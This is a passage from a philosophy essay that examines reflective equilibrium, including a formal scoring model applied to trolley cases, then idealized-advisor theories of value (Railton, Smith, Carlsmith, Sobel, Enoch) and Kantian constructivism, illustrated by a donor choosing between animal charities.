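- *Account* is how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply counts as a mismatch of 1. Each sentence that the theory implies, but on which she has no view, counts as 0.3.
- *Systematicity* is how much the theory implies with few principles. Its shortfall is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences that follow from the theory, including the principles themselves.
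- *Faithfulness* is how much she has kept of her starting commitments. Each one she has dropped or reversed counts as 1, and new commitments cost nothing.

For account and faithfulness, we add up the mismatches and divide by the number of sentences in the pool, treating a sentence and its negation as one. For all three measures, we then square the fraction and subtract it from 1, so a perfect score is 1 and small failings cost little. The overall score is a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1:

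Z = αA × Account + αS × Systematicity + αF × Faithfulness

The person first picks the theory that gives the highest Z with her current commitments. She then keeps that theory and picks the commitments that give the highest Z with it. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything, choosing at random between tied options. The process always ends because Z never falls and a finite pool allows only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

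Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, runs the model on four sentences from the debate about trolley cases:

- **Judge:** a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- **Switch:** a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman and not five.
- **Bridge:** a bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save the five.
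- **Let Die:** a person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

Let Die implies that Judge and Bridge are true and that Switch is false. Someone starts by accepting Judge, Switch and Bridge and has no view on Let Die. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

In the first step she chooses a theory. Let Die contradicts one of her commitments and implies one sentence she has no view on, so its mismatches add up to 1.3. Account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894, and Z is 0.942. If she instead adopted her three commitments as three separate principles, account would rise to 0.994, but systematicity would fall to 0.75 and Z to 0.909, so she chooses Let Die. In the second step she adjusts her commitments to fit the theory by accepting Let Die and reversing Switch. No further revision raises the score.

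The table compares this end state with two in which she keeps all her starting judgments.

| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let Die is the theory; she accepts it and reverses Switch | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9938 |
| Judge, Switch and Bridge are three principles; she rejects Let Die | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 |
| Let Die is the theory; she accepts it and keeps Switch anyway | 0.9375 | 1 | 1 | 0.9656 |

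She gives up Switch because doing so lowers her score less than keeping all three as separate principles. Reversing one starting judgment out of four sentences lowers faithfulness by (1/4)², or 0.0625, which lowers the score by 0.00625 after weighting. Keeping all three as separate principles lowers systematicity by (2/4)², or 0.25, which lowers the score by 0.0875, fourteen times as much. With only Judge and Switch as principles, and Bridge unexplained, the score is about 0.927, which is still much lower than if she gives up Switch. The last row of the table scores better than the consistent alternative above it, even though the person in it accepts a judgment that her theory denies. A high score therefore does not guarantee consistency, and Beisbart and colleagues make consistency a separate requirement for reflective equilibrium.

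### Who sets the weights

The result depends on how much each measure counts. If faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity, keeping three separate principles scores higher than reversing Switch. With weights of 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, for example, the same steps lead her to keep all three judgments and reject Let Die, for a score of 0.9875 against 0.975. So the dispute between conservative and radical versions of the method is partly about how much weight to give faithfulness relative to systematicity.

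Beisbart and colleagues say defenders of the method could argue that certain weights are part of what reflective equilibrium is, that the right weights vary with the topic, or that each person may set her own. They note that if each person sets her own, the method gives little specific advice and may seem arbitrary. Their own examples use 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. Freivogel searched many combinations for weights that often led to a *full* equilibrium, where the score is the highest possible and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. That is a sensible way to study the model, but it doesn't show that a person ought to care so much more about simplicity than about her starting judgments.

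Even with fixed weights, the result may depend on chance. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person starts with five consistent judgments, and two incompatible principles each explain three of them. The two principles do equally well, so a random choice during the process decides which one she ends up with. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) simulated four versions of the model, including the original, over a broad range of weights and starting commitments. The results depended so heavily on the set-up, including the weights and the size of the sentence pool, that they could not draw a general conclusion about how well the versions perform.

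### Unreliable starting points

In 1979 Richard Brandt objected that nobody had shown why a person's initial confidence in a moral belief should make it credible. Without such a reason, a coherent set of moral beliefs could still be fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath illustrated the objection in 2010 with the judgment that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. Someone might believe this calmly, confidently and with nothing to gain. It would then count as a considered judgment, and it might survive the later adjustment of judgments and principles to fit each other.

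According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process of identifying our judgments, learning more about them and perhaps changing them when we see which principles would explain them. Screening out bad judgments beforehand would require moral standards that we had not yet examined. Knight adds that science has the same limitation. If a researcher believes that God created fruit flies within the last 10,000 years and that religious duty forbids considering evidence to the contrary, careful study of fruit flies will not make those beliefs reasonable.

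These replies show that no method can correct everyone's judgments, but they don't fully answer Brandt. In the trolley example, the person gave up Switch because one simple principle explained the other two judgments. She would have done the same if Switch had been the only true judgment of the three. Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude, as Brandt had, that some starting judgments must be credible for a reason besides coherence. Coherence can then strengthen their support. Similarly, witnesses who agree are more convincing than a single witness, but only if each has some tendency to tell the truth.

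Judgments about some subjects clearly have such a tendency. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of grammar, where linguists adjust proposed rules to fit native speakers' judgments and overrule a few judgments to fit the rules. This works because a language is a tool for communication, and people could not use it if most of them were usually wrong about what counts as correct. On Millgram's account, Rawls's political project has a similar justification, because institutions are stable only if they seem reasonable to the people who live under them. Millgram argues that such reasons are specific to their subjects and do not make reflective equilibrium a method for every subject. Similarly, Mara's judgments have some authority about what she cares about, since her caring is partly what makes them true, but they have no such automatic authority about what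 she ought to care about.

Peter Singer distrusts the judgments themselves. In brain-imaging studies, the thought of pushing a man off a bridge activated areas associated with emotion more strongly than the thought of diverting a trolley. Singer thinks this is because our ancestors faced killing at close quarters for a very long time, while killing someone by diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. How long a way of killing has existed makes no moral difference, so he thinks we should not build a theory to match such reactions.

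Folke Tersman replied that a wide equilibrium can take this into account. We can refuse to count judgments with such an origin as considered, or admit them and revise them once we know where they came from. This could reverse the outcome of the trolley example, since on Singer's account the suspect judgment is Bridge, not Switch. But the reply helps only people who know about the distortion. Kauppinen and Hirvelä also object to rejecting moral judgments wholesale, because we need a moral judgment about what is relevant to say that evolution pushed a judgment in a morally irrelevant direction. Evolution probably also encouraged the belief that pain is bad, and few people think that belief is mistaken.

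### Whether it is a method at all

Wide equilibrium may have no content of its own if it can accommodate every objection. When someone shows that a class of judgments is unreliable, a defender of the method can add that finding to the background theories and carry on as before. Singer called the method "close to vacuous" for this reason. Joseph Raz thought that it merely returns us to the usual arguments about the merits of different theories and ways of arguing, and so is not a method in moral philosophy.

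Scanlon accepted most of the charge but thought the method still rules out declaring in advance that one class of judgments or principles is already justified from elsewhere, or that another class cannot count. Singer argued that if the method can reject all our ordinary moral beliefs, it becomes indistinguishable from building an ethical system on self-evident axioms. Knight answered that someone who rejects many ordinary beliefs need not end up with axioms. Such a person will more likely hold revised beliefs that remain open to the same kind of revision, and may simply give less weight to judgments that favour their relatives.

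Scanlon and Knight show that the method rules out some ways of forming a view. But a person who follows it still does not know whether to revise her principle or her judgment. The formal model does give an answer, because someone has chosen its weights. Defenders must therefore choose between a wide, informal version that can accommodate almost any criticism but gives little guidance, and a formal version that gives guidance but relies on weights nobody has justified.

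Kauppinen and Hirvelä propose understanding as a more modest aim. Someone may know that bombing innocent civilians is wrong even though her moral theory permits it. But she will not understand *why* it is wrong, or have a principled way to say when it might be permissible. Working towards equilibrium would help with both, even if it did not make her belief more likely to be true.

### Mara's equilibrium

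Mara judges that suffering is bad in any animal and that she should keep supporting the dog shelter. The principle that one should give where it prevents the most suffering explains her first judgment but contradicts her second. She then tries the principle that people owe most to the animals they have bred to depend on them, which seems to explain her loyalty to dogs but also covers hens. She could narrow it to animals that have learned to trust people, but she would need a reason besides wanting to protect the shelter. She also has to decide whether being moved more by a familiar animal is a bias. If she decides it is, she may move the money. If not, she may keep giving to the dogs and accept a weaker principle about suffering. Her principles and judgments could end in agreement either way.

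Of the four tests for a procedure, the method does best on whether its result can matter to the person using it. She builds the result from things she already accepts and makes each revision because a consideration moved her. Even if she changed her mind radically, she would have gone through the change herself.

The method mostly meets the requirement that its steps can be stated without using the values they are meant to find. For example, the instruction "revise until they agree" does not mention dogs or hens. But Rawls's entry conditions assume that anger and self-interest distort judgment, and Mara may have to decide whether her affection for dogs distorts hers too. In the formal model, the weight on faithfulness determines how far she should defer to her present values, which is close to the question she began with.

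This method does not reliably give a definite result. The informal version leaves Mara with at least two stable positions, and the formal one gives different answers depending on the weights. In Freivogel's simulations, one set of starting judgments could also lead to more than one full equilibrium.

Whether she has a reason to accept the result depends on what the procedure is for. If it is meant to discover independent facts about value, she needs grounds for thinking that her starting judgments were roughly right, and their agreement with one another does not provide those grounds. If it is constitutive, meaning that following it is what makes a result correct, the problem is that she could have reached the opposite view just as properly. Either way, she can now explain to her friends why she gives to the dogs or why she stopped, and answer their questions about horses.

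## What a fully informed self would want

Mara could bring her judgments and principles into agreement without ever having seen a hen farm. If she has only a vague idea of what happens there, her equilibrium rests on that idea. Many philosophers have therefore proposed consulting the attitudes she would have if she knew more, imagined better or reasoned more carefully. They call this imagined improvement an *idealization*.

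People already defer to better-informed versions of themselves. Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison. Another person wants to see a man hanged, until he learns that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. In both cases, the information seems to have improved the person's desire.

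### What each version idealizes

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick considered defining the good as what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The emotional part matters because someone who plans to move abroad may know that she will be lonely without sensing how it will feel. Sidgwick idealized the person's foresight and left her other traits unchanged. The definition did not fully satisfy him because it leaves out what a person *ought* to desire, and in the end he required that her desires be in harmony with reason.

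Roderick Firth applied idealization to morality in 1952. On his theory, an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows every non-ethical fact and can imagine all of them vividly. The observer is consistent, has no special interest in particular people or emotions toward them, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth left out ethical knowledge because an observer who already knew which acts were right would make the definition circular. But an observer without attachments is not much help to Mara, who wants to know how much her attachment to dogs should count.

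In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires through a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it bears on her desire, without anyone praising, rewarding or threatening her. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process and irrational if the process would extinguish it. He thought that people acquire many desires and aversions through association, and that thinking about the facts in this way can undo the association. For example, a man who has disliked all dogs since one bit him might lose his aversion by repeatedly picturing how rarely dogs bite.

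Brandt's version comes closest to a procedure someone could start today, and its steps do not mention what is good. But vivid, accurate information can change a desire in ways that don't look like progress. Allan Gibbard objected in 1990 that if he dwelt on what was going on in his companions' digestive systems, he might no longer want to dine with them. Losing that desire would hardly show that his wish for company was irrational.

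On David Lewis's (1989) theory, something is a value if we would value it when we had the fullest possible *imaginative acquaintance* with it. To value something is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value them. As David Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Lewis required accurate imagination, not knowledge of every fact.

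In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith idealized reasoning as well. His *fully rational* self has all relevant true beliefs and no false ones. She also deliberates correctly, which includes looking for general desires that would explain and unify her particular ones. This process resembles reflective equilibrium. According to Smith, a person has reason to do something if and only if this self would want her to do it in her actual circumstances.

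### Copying the ideal self or taking its advice

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, and milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and makes no mistakes in choosing means to his ends. Even knowing how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them because they would soon help. On Railton's account, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, though he wants milk.

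Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, rather than what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. Lonnie-Plus has no wish to learn anything, for example, because he already knows everything. If Lonnie copied him, he would never ask a doctor a question. Railton's approach avoids this mistake, which philosophers call the *conditional fallacy*. Here, the mistake arises because imagining Lonnie as fully informed removes the ignorance that gave him a reason to ask.

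Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, illustrates the same distinction with an example that Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands, so on the *exemplar* model, where she should do what her ideal self would do, she should shake hands too. But if the actual player walks over, she will lose control and hit her opponent. An ideal self who knows this would want her to leave the court and calm down. On the *advisor* model she should do what her ideal self would want her to do, which is the more sensible answer.

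An advisor still has to decide which of the person's traits to accept as given. The player's temper is one of her circumstances, but if a man wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, his desire should not count in favour of drinking it. Tubert proposes dividing desires by whether they depend on other desires. I want to catch the number 5 bus because I want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there, so an advisor can overrule my desire to catch the bus if my belief is false. If my desire to go to the beach does not depend on another desire, the advisor must accept it, along with the limits on what I can do.

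This gives Tubert's advisor a clear but limited job. If Mara's concern for dogs is a final value that rests on no other desire, the advisor can tell her which shelter would do more with her money but has to hold the concern itself fixed.

*Good advice and rational action* (2000) raises a practical objection, arguing that nobody has access to what their fully rational self would advise, and that people take advice only from other people. This troubles Railton less, because he thinks we can learn about our interests without consulting an imaginary advisor. In his example, Lonnie happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up, feels better, and buys more. After clear drinks help him on several trips, he comes to want them when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why.

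For Railton, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make the drinks good for him, and Lonnie-Plus wants them for Lonnie *because* they are good for him. Railton compares this with radioactive decay, where an ideally informed person would assign an event a certain probability because the physical facts give it that probability, and not the reverse. Railton's advisor is therefore part of a tracking procedure, although the facts it tracks are largely about Lonnie himself.

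That works well for drinks, which are a means to health. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, considers things that are good for their own sake. David is miserable in a foreign city and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music is good for him in itself. If it is good because he already loves music, what is good for him depends on his attitudes and not on independent facts. If he would come to love music only in an idealized state, it is unclear why that love should count for David now, when he feels nothing for music.

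Railton could answer that an undeveloped capacity to love music is a fact about David as he is, even if he has no attitude towards music yet. This seems a fair answer, but David probably also has the capacity to love chess, gambling and religious ritual, and his capacities alone do not determine which of these loves an advisor should want for him.

### Which mistakes are only about means

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) defines a general version of the theory, called *idealizing subjectivism*. On this view, something is valuable for its own sake, relative to a person, if and only if she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization, and *because* she would have them. Different versions use different attitudes, such as desires, judgments or commitments. The "because" means that her idealized attitudes make the thing valuable, rather than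 detecting a value it already had, so the idealization is a constitutive procedure.

Carlsmith wants the theory to explain how people can be wrong about what to value, and lists eight kinds of case.

| Mistake | Case | What the improved person would do | Is it only an error about means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but it is an unconscious robot made by aliens | stop caring about its happiness | Yes |
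| Poor self-knowledge | Betty is passionate about a cause and does not see that she wants to impress a friend | reject her passion | No |
| Unexamined theory | Cindy aims to raise average well-being and has not seen what this implies | aim at total well-being | No |
| Lack of vividness | Denny knows that $10,000 would save several lives, but leans towards buying a grand piano | donate the money | No |
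| Weak will | Ernesto will die under a boulder unless he cuts off his hand, and he does not want to | want himself to cut it off | Not only |
| Incoherence | Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | break the circle | No |
| Inconsistency | Giovanni thinks we must ruin a suit to save a drowning child, but may buy a suit when the money could save a distant one, and sees no relevant difference | look for a difference | No |
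| Vicious desire | Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she did not | drop the desire | No |

Alfred wants to make a conscious animal happy, and taking a robot to the park doesn't do that. When he learns that the puppy is a robot, he keeps the same end but stops pursuing it in a way that cannot work. Hume would have approved of this correction.

Betty's case looks similar but differs because she learns something about herself and nothing new about the cause. Another person might make the same discovery and go on supporting the cause because it is a good one. Betty's passion counts as a mistake only because she herself would disown a passion with that origin.

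Denny knows all the facts about what his money could do. If vividly imagining the children he could save would move him to donate, vividly imagining himself at the piano might change his mind again. We could ask him to imagine both equally vividly, but it isn't clear how to compare how vividly he imagines a stranger's survival with how vividly he imagines a Schubert sonata.

Ernesto's case is partly about means, because cutting off his hand is the only way to stay alive, but he already knows this. To call his refusal a mistake, we have to favor what he wants when calm over what he wants when frightened. Francene can lose money by paying for one exchange of holidays after another, but that does not tell her which of her preferences to change. Giovanni and Harriet could also resolve their conflicts in more than one way, and Cindy could accept the odd implications of her theory.

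Carlsmith suspects that the theory appeals to people partly because they confuse it with the simpler task of correcting errors about means. That seems right, since the examples people find most convincing involve poison, petrol and milk, and none of them calls the person's end into question. For every other row in the table, defenders of the theory must either favour one of the person's attitudes over another or claim that the improvement will settle the conflict. They also face the problem of choosing the improvements without relying on the values those improvements are meant to produce.

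### One mind and many lives

Even the demand for information is hard to meet when the options are whole lives. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argued that theories which rank lives by a fully informed person's preferences are unworkable. To compare the lives open to her, this person has to know what each would be like to live, and Sobel examined how she might find out. Gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs the argument.

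She could not learn everything about the lives from accurate reports, because some experiences give people information that they can't get in any other way. A person who has never had a child, a religious conversion or a severe depression can know a great deal about each and still be unable to predict what it would be like.

Alternatively, she might live all the lives one after another and remember them. Then the earlier lives would affect the later ones. In Sobel's example, after a few lives she can no longer experience a first kiss as someone who has never kissed anybody. Many lives include innocence and inexperience, which a person who remembers other lives can't have. The order of the lives would matter too.

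Suppose, then, that she forgets each life before she begins the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. This makes every first kiss new to her, but she must still compare the lives from some point of view. As a nun, she thought the nun's life far better than the stockbroker's, and as a stockbroker, she thought the opposite. Remembering both judgments does not settle which she should accept. If she has a third point of view of her own, we need a reason to trust it over the other two.

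Gwern replies that Sobel's argument demands too much because it assumes that the ideal self must never err. People make rough comparisons between lives all the time, and a theory that only had to be roughly right could use a less informed judge. This reply suits Railton's theory, since his advisor could misread the facts about a person and still be useful. It helps idealizing subjectivism less, because if the ideal self's attitudes *make* something valuable, there is no independent fact about its value for those attitudes to approximate.

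A reader of the essay had a better suggestion for that case. If equally well-informed versions of a person would recommend different lives, perhaps neither life is better for her. That need not be a flaw in the theory, just as a definition of "bald" is not flawed because it leaves some cases undecided. The suggestion saves the theory, but the theory then gives no definite result in some cases, which may well include the hard choices for which people want a procedure.

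One can also deny that the ideal self needs to live the lives. Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis Gwern summarizes, argued that a judge could assess a life perfectly from facts about it, and doubted that knowing what something is like matters much to evaluating it. But Sidgwick, Railton and Lewis all required vivid imagination because they thought that dry facts often fail to move people as they should. Railton considers a more promising way to do without the ideal self. If we had a general theory of how people's desires vary with their beliefs, we could apply it to the facts about Lonnie and work out what he would want without imagining Lonnie-Plus. Railton admits that this depends on some big "ifs", including whether the order in which Lonnie learns things matters.

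Loeb largely agreed with Sobel. He doubted that anyone could learn enough in a lifetime, and pointed out that a verdict might change with every new piece of information. Brandt had limited the relevant information to what was available from the science of the person's day, but then what is good for someone would depend on what scientists have published. According to Loeb, these theories are meant to respect two intuitions that no single theory can accommodate. Roughly, these are that a person's good must connect with what motivates her and that better-informed people are better judges of their good. As we add to someone's knowledge, she seems to gain authority, but we have less reason to expect her motives to stay the same.

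### Advice from a stranger

Gwern thinks many of these difficulties come from limits of human minds that a sufficiently powerful mind would not share. But such a mind would be less like Mara's, so it is harder to explain why she should listen to it.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) starts with choices between a religious life and a secular one, or a career in art and one in business. Each option would make us a different person, with different loves and hates. Kurt Norlin's 1995 review of the article describes two objections that she bases on this.

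One objection is that an informed self may care about things that the actual person does not. For example, a woman without empathy may freely tell her friends about their faults. Her informed self would need empathy to understand fully how this hurts them, but she may not care what an empathetic version of herself wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to.

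Rosati's other objection is that the idea of the advisor is incoherent. Suppose the woman must choose between cultivating her sympathy and remaining deliberately obtuse. A normal person has to be a certain kind of person already to appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so adaptable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. This resembles Sobel's problem about the nun and the stockbroker, but Rosati emphasizes character rather than experience, which is Sobel's focus.

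Carlsmith imagines a more extreme case, a version of himself called Galaxy Joe with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe favours a world full of intricate patterns of light that compute something he can't explain to a human being. He warns Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same improvements, but he still cannot tell whether Galaxy Joe has understood something precious or has turned into an alien.

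Norlin replies that Rosati has shown that the advisor is hard to imagine, but has not proved that there could not be one. He also suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is *capable* of knowing. That would keep the advisor recognizable but weaken the advice. If the tactless woman is incapable of empathy, her advisor will be too, and will not fully understand what is wrong with her behaviour.

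Alexander Sarch (2010) disputes the premise behind Rosati's first objection, that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. He considers five arguments for the premise and rejects them all. If he is right, an advisor's verdict could be true of the woman even if it never moved her. But a procedure for finding values would still fail one of the four tests if its result could never matter to her, even if that result were true.

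Rosati also complained that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, and so cannot properly deal with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motives include ideals about what kind of person to be. This helps someone like Harriet, who already wishes she were less cruel, but not someone who has no such wish.

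In Sobel's view, advice from a better-informed self is much less alien than it sounds. If I would love butter pecan ice cream after trying it, then it suits me, even though I have no desire for it today. Visitors who ask locals where to eat do not worry that the answer will give them somebody else's desires. These examples answer the claim that only present desires can connect a person with her good, but they involve small changes that leave most of the person as she was. When Lonnie-Plus recommends water, he is much more like a helpful local than Galaxy Joe is.

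### Why improve the judge?

David Enoch raised an objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that would remain even if all these difficulties were solved. He asked why anyone who thinks attitudes create value should care about improved attitudes. It makes sense to check that a watch has a charged battery because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, whatever it showed would be correct, and a flat battery would not be a defect. Similarly, a realist, who thinks value is independent of attitudes, has a good reason to prefer an informed judge, who is more likely to notice what is valuable. Someone who thinks attitudes create value cannot give this reason.

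Theories that count whatever a person actually desires as good for him have absurd results. They imply, for example, that it is good for a man to drink petrol he mistakes for gin. Enoch granted, for the sake of argument, that idealizing desires does better. But if people idealize only to get the answers they already consider right, they are relying on a standard of rightness that their theory says does not exist. Enoch added that any number of theories could be constructed to fit those answers, so a good fit isn't enough to justify one.

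Lewis had also justified idealizing on the grounds that it matches ordinary practice. When we are unsure whether something would be good, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch agreed that people do this, but argued that they do it because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that there is an independent value to detect. He conceded that his argument does not work against someone who calls this belief a confusion and proposes idealized attitudes as a replacement for it. Sobel notes that this is a large concession, because Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories in roughly that spirit.

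Sobel's main reply is that there is something independent of value to get right, namely what the options are like. Researchers who want to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best may vary the order of the flavours and have her cleanse her palate between samples. They do this so that she tastes each one properly, and they need no opinion about which flavour she *should* like best. Similarly, a desire that depends on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option. If desires are what make things good for people, it is natural to give authority to the desires that really are for the options themselves.

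Sobel also rejects Enoch's assumption that subjectivists should start from actual desires. The supposed reason to start there is that a person's good must not be alien to her. But many people feel alienated from some of their actual desires, and few feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more.

Sobel's reply succeeds against the claim that subjectivists have no reason to idealize. He gives them a simple reason that does not assume any independent truth about value. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's reason justifies much less idealizing than most of these theories need. It explains why Alfred's informed attitude should count, and perhaps why Denny's should, if he has never really pictured what saving a life means. It doesn't cover Betty, whose discovery is about her own motives, or Ernesto, who sees perfectly well what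 lies ahead. It doesn't cover Francene either, since she could forecast all three holidays perfectly and still prefer them in a circle. Nor does it explain why we would rather Gibbard's dinner guest forgot his accurate picture of his companions' digestion.

So a subjectivist can defend correcting people's understanding of what they are choosing. If she also wants the ideal self to be calmer, kinder or more consistent than the actual one, Enoch's question remains unanswered.

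### Mara's advisor

Railton's advisor would tell Mara what is good *for her*, but she wants to know what to value, so she needs a broader version such as Smith's or Carlsmith's. She already believes the figures about hens. She lacks a vivid understanding of a hen's life in a cage and a stray dog's life on the street, and perhaps no human can imagine either from the inside. Suppose she gets as close as she can by working for a month on a poultry farm and a month at the shelter. If she still puts dogs first, idealizing subjectivism implies that dogs come first for her, unless some further improvement would change her mind. If she now puts hens first, it matters whether she copies her informed self or takes its advice. Informed Mara would send all the money to the hen charity. But she might advise the actual Mara to leave half of it with the shelter, knowing that the actual Mara would miss the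 dogs, cancel a payment to hens within a year and never set up another.

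## What acting and valuing commit an agent to

Enoch asked why anyone who thinks attitudes create value should prefer the attitudes of an improved judge. One answer is that acting or valuing commits an agent to some standards. The usual example is that having an end commits an agent to taking the necessary means. Suppose someone says she is determined to catch the six o'clock train and knows she must leave now, but sees no reason to leave. We'd doubt that she was determined to catch it.

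Philosophers who build on this idea are called *constructivists*. They hold that truths about what to value follow from practical reasoning itself, or from the standpoint of someone who already values something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, the term entered moral theory with Rawls's 1980 lectures on Kant. Kantian constructivists think every agent is committed to morality, while Humean constructivists think an agent is committed to little beyond what her own values imply.

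### Kant's universal law test

Kant held that we should act only on a *maxim* that we can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy that includes its purpose. Rawls's *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy* (2000) restates the test in four steps.

1. State the maxim: "I will do X in circumstances C to bring about Y, unless Z." It must make sense given the person's desires and beliefs, and it must give her real reasons.
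2. Generalize it: everyone is to do X in those circumstances for that purpose.
3. Turn it into a law of nature: everyone always does so, as if by instinct.
4. Add this law to the existing laws of nature and work out what life would be like once its effects had settled. Rawls calls the result the "adjusted social world".

She may act on the maxim only if she could intend to act on it as a member of that world and could also will that world to exist.

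Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. In the adjusted social world, everyone in his position tries to do the same. People there know this from experience, and Kant thought they would laugh at such promises. The man cannot get money this way in that world, so he cannot intend to, because it is irrational to plan what one knows to be impossible. Rawls adds that we must imagine this world as having always existed, since otherwise the man could plan to make his fortune before the lenders caught on.

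The man's plan relies on other people maintaining the practice of promising, which his own policy would destroy if everyone followed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that we must never act on a maxim that fails in this way. The argument doesn't depend on how unpleasant a world without promises would be.

The second condition, that she could will the world, is harder to apply. Someone could easily follow a policy of never helping others in a world where nobody helps anybody. Kant objected that this person could not *will* such a world, because he would sometimes need help himself. Rawls points out that the same reasoning would also rule out a policy of helping, because in a world where everyone helps, a person will sometimes very much want not to. He suggests repairing the test by asking whether the world would meet people's "true human needs",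 and by specifying what the person judging it may know about her own place in it. But this requires a view about which needs are the true ones, which is already a view about what matters in a life.

### Changing the description

The verdict on the borrower also depends on how he words his maxim. If it specifies the lender, the date and the colour of his tie, everyone could act on it and there would still be only one lie, so people would go on trusting promises. Rawls's first step excludes these details because they aren't among the man's reasons for lying. He would still lie if they were different.

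A narrow maxim can be sincere, however. Suppose a father would never lie for money except to pay for his child's operation. In his adjusted social world, every parent in that position lies, so lenders grow wary of anyone who mentions an operation. His plan still works because he can say he is mending a roof, and most people who borrow for roofs are honest. His maxim, "I will lie when my child needs an operation," therefore passes the first condition, although "I will lie when I need money" fails it. He might also be willing to live in a world where people occasionally cheated him for such a reason.

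That verdict may be right, but it depended on including the operation in the description, which the four steps neither required nor prevented. Wording can also make an innocent policy fail the test. Suppose Mara resolves to give to whichever charity other people neglect. If everyone did this by instinct, no charity would stay neglected, and she could not carry out her policy. She can pass the test by describing the same gift as one that goes where it will do the most good.

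Kantians want the verdict to depend on some differences in how an act is described. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, uses an example from Plato in which I refuse to return your weapon. My maxim is bad if I refuse because I want the weapon, but good if I refuse because you have gone mad and may hurt someone, even though I do the same thing in both cases. The purpose must therefore be part of what we test. We still need to know which other features of a situation belong in the maxim, and Rawls says that applying the test takes a moral sensibility that people develop by growing up in a society. He considers it a serious misconception to treat the test as an algorithm.

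### From needing a reason to valuing everyone

Someone who could describe every maxim correctly might still ask why she should care whether it passes Kant's test. Kant's answer starts from the idea of a free will, which must act on some law because it would otherwise act for no reason. Nothing outside the will may choose that law, so the only remaining requirement is that whatever it chooses be a law. Korsgaard accepts this but denies that it establishes morality, because it does not determine whom the law covers. A person could make it her law to act on every passing desire, or to serve her own interests over a lifetime, so Korsgaard adds an argument of her own.

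1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. While they are reflecting, the desire alone is not enough, and they need a reason.
2. To treat a desire as a reason is to endorse acting on it, and this takes a principle.
3. The principle expresses a *practical identity*, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being someone's friend or a member of a religion.
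4. She could give up many of these identities, but she must have some, because without any she would have no reasons and could not act.
5. She needs an identity because she is human, meaning an animal that reflects on its desires. When she acts on any identity, she treats meeting this need as important. So she must value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are not private. Other people can give her reasons just by addressing her. So she must value their humanity too.

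The first four steps explain some familiar experiences, such as refusing to do something because "I couldn't live with myself". They also allow terrible identities. G. A. Cohen, in a commentary on the lectures, imagined a Mafioso whose sense of who he is requires ruthless loyalty to his gang. To show that this man ought to change, Korsgaard needs steps 5 and 6, which are the two steps that critics reject. Brown (2013), in a thesis on the lectures, sorts the critical responses in nearly the same way, into those about practical identity and those about respecting humanity in others.

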